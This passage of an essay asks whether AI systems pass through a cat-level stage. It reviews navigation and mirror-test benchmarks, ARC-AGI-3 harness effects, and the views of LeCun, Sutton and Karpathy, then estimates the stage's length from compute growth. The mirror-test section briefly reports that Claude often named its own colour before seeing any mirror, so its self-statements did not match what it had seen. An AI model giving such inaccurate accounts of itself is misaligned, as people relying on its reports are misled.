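Clumsy steering can't be the whole explanation, because models also got lost in simpler worlds. *SocialGrid* (2026) had eight models find their way to tasks in a flat grid of four rooms. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only half of its tasks. When a planning program suggested the route, GPT-OSS-120B completed them all, but the other seven models still didn't complete all of theirs. *NavSpace* (2025) gave leading models spoken-style directions that depend on distances, floors and the layout of a building, and found no sign that a sense of space had emerged from their general training. Small networks built for navigation did no better. Some of them were good at ordinary route instructions but did badly on these, which suggests that they had learned to follow the usual kind of instruction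 without learning the space.

The best models do well on a version of the mirror test, which most animals fail, although chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and magpies have shown signs of recognising themselves. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a simulated body whose colour they couldn't see directly. Each model had to find an unlabelled mirror, work out its own colour and go to the matching cube. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in about 90% of runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in about 71%. Ministral 3 14B, a much smaller model, succeeded in about 10%, although it usually looked in the mirror first. Gemma4 26B looked every time but still chose the wrong cube in more than 40% of runs.

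This is less like the animal test than it sounds, because the models were told to find the cube of their own colour, and an elephant can't be given such instructions. In about 60% of runs, Claude also named a colour for itself before any mirror came into view, so its statements about itself were a poor guide to what it had seen.

On the small-AGI view, a system that recognises itself in a mirror should easily be able to find its way between four rooms. These tests used different models, so they can't prove that one system has both the strength and the weakness. They also compared the models with children or with one another, not with cats. The Animal-AI models date from 2024, so those results may be out of date, since results on unfamiliar games changed completely in 2026.

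### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the third set of tests from ARC Prize, consists of small games instead of the grid puzzles used in the first two. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. It is perhaps the AI test that most resembles what an animal does when it arrives somewhere new. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

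The low scores puzzled OpenAI. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that passes a model its observations and decides what it can remember. ARC Prize uses two:

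- The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets long.

In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning.

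Then, in September 2026, came GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | Official | below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning switched off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news reports compare, come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold gain. TNW also notes that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at full effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The system's memory mattered more than how long it reasoned. Similarly, learning in the networks of Kirsch and colleagues depended more on working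 memory than on the number of parameters.

Astra's score with the Standard harness is better for ranking it against other models, because every model gets the same help. I expect the other score to be better for comparing Astra with animals, because a cat's memory is part of the cat and cats are tested with it intact.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called it a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The result weakens the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen. It doesn't settle whether they can do what a cat does, because the games, unlike a mouse running under a sofa, wait for the player's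 next move and are easy to write down as rules.

### Mathematicians that may lose to a cat

AI systems have not acquired abilities in an order that fits a single range from animal to human. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and nobody would place such a system below a cat. If there were a single range, a system above the cat should also be able to do nearly everything a cat can, as people mostly can, except in smell and jumping.

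Moravec's paradox is that the things that come most naturally to people are the hardest to teach a machine. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, the accepted explanation is that these things seem easy because evolution has made us very good at them, and human designers can't easily outdo evolution. Evolution never prepared us to multiply large numbers or move mountains of earth, so even simple machines like calculators and bulldozers do these better than we do. If this explanation is right, machines should overtake us first at the abilities evolution worked on least, which is nearly the reverse of the order in which animals acquired them.

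A clumsy robot is weak evidence about whether the best AI systems have the abilities of a cat, because its performance also depends on its body and onboard computer. Mecattaf and colleagues describe robots in which a language model writes only the high-level plan, and they note that tests on real robots need a lot of extra training and are slow, costly and sometimes unsafe. According to the 2022 argument, a computer small and cool enough to fit in a typical robot can read its memory at a few hundred gigabytes a second at most, which is comparable to a honeybee's brain. Running the AI system in a data centre avoids this limit but creates other problems. A simulated arena avoids the problems of physical bodies and small computers, but Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been the main difficulty in some of the tasks there too.

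Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, often uses the cat as his example. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that language models were less intelligent than a house cat, which has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan. He wants machines to learn a model of the physical world from video and other sensory data. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* similarly argues that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. It says researchers have worked on this for years and that the obstacle isn't a lack of data or compute.

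LeCun's points about reasoning and planning are now hard to defend, because a system that works out the rules of an unknown game and wins in fewer moves than most people is doing both by any ordinary standard. His points about the physical world and lasting memory have held up better. Models still got lost in simulated buildings in 2025, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. Researchers are still designing tests for understanding of the physical world. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), for example, describes one for systems that generate video, in which an object goes into a container and the container then moves. To understand what happened, a system has to keep updating where the hidden object is.

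Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a thin layer on top. This is close to the small-AGI view, because it implies that an animal with a brain of a few grams has nearly everything that makes a mind general. Sutton also objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

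One online commenter argues that someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but not more general, and that people are hardly more general than chimpanzees. Animals constantly predict what they are about to see, hear and feel, and learn when they are wrong. The commenter says that anyone who built an artificial mouse that learned this way could probably scale it up to a human fairly easily, since a mouse's brain has much the same parts as ours. The commenter thinks it could then go beyond human level, because learning from the physical world doesn't have the limit that imitating human writing does, where returns should diminish once a model matches the writers.

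The limit on imitation may be real, but it has not held back language models as a whole. Developers added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for being right whether or not a person would have said the same thing, and models have since solved problems that mathematicians couldn't. The claim about scaling up a mouse is also less certain than it sounds. Much bigger mammals, including pilot whales and humans, evolved with the same brain parts, but only humans build telescopes. If language and culture account for most of the difference, a mouse with a thousand times more neurons might be very clever for a rodent without reaching human intelligence. However, engineers could give it text from the internet to learn from, which they can't do for a whale.

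Karpathy rejects the comparison with animals. In his interview with Patel, he said that AI researchers are building systems that learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, and that these are more like ghosts than animals. Animals are born with a great deal that evolution has built in, so a zebra can run within minutes of birth. In his view, training on text is a crude substitute for evolution and produces a different kind of mind. On this account, language models never went through a cat-like stage, because they began with fragments of human culture and have since been developing towards abilities that animals already have, such as exploring, finding their way and remembering what happened the day before.

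I think this describes the systems built so far better, mainly because it predicts the order in which their abilities appeared. It isn't evidence against a small AGI of another kind. Sutton and LeCun are discussing machines that nobody has built yet, and a machine that learned the way a squirrel does might well pass through a squirrel's level of intelligence.

### How long would a cat-level stage last?

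Suppose somebody does build such a machine, and its level rises with compute. If the human level takes G times as much compute as the cat level, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the stage lasts:

Years = ln(G) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models is fivefold growth in training compute a year. The reassessment of Cotra's report uses a slightly lower figure of 3.6, or 10.7 when better methods count as extra compute. The gaps are the ones for neurons or brain mass, for synapses and for lifetime operations:

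| Gap between cat and human | Growth of 3.6× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 10.7×, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 3.1 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 170-fold | 4.0 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 5,000-fold | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | 3.6 years |

The gaps in the first two rows are in running compute, but the growth rates are for training compute, so those rows assume that the bigger system trains for as long as the smaller one. If it must train for longer, as people take longer to learn than cats do, the last row applies.

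A more important assumption is that the first cat-level system uses all the compute its makers can get. That was reasonable when a cat's lifetime total of 2 × 10^21 operations was near the limit of what they could get. GPT-3 used 150 times as much in 2020, so at fivefold growth a year the largest language models would have passed the cat's total in about 2017. GPT-4 had passed the human figure by 2023. On these numbers, the cat-level stage is already over, and during it people saw a series of steadily better chatbots.

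A new method discovered now would start with hardware far more powerful than a cat's brain. Ten H100 chips could perform a cat's lifetime of operations in about three days. At the same optimistic speed, a cluster of 100,000 similar chips could perform a human's in under two days. The wait between cat level and human level could then be weeks, depending on how soon somebody could get time on a large cluster and how much work it took to make the method run there.

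It could also be much longer, if the machine has to learn from the physical world. A human upbringing takes about 10^9 seconds, and physical events, such as a cup falling, take as long for a robot as for a child. Developers could speed up learning with simulations or with thousands of robots that share what they learn. But some lessons depend on earlier ones, as running depends on walking, and adding robots doesn't let them skip the earlier lessons.
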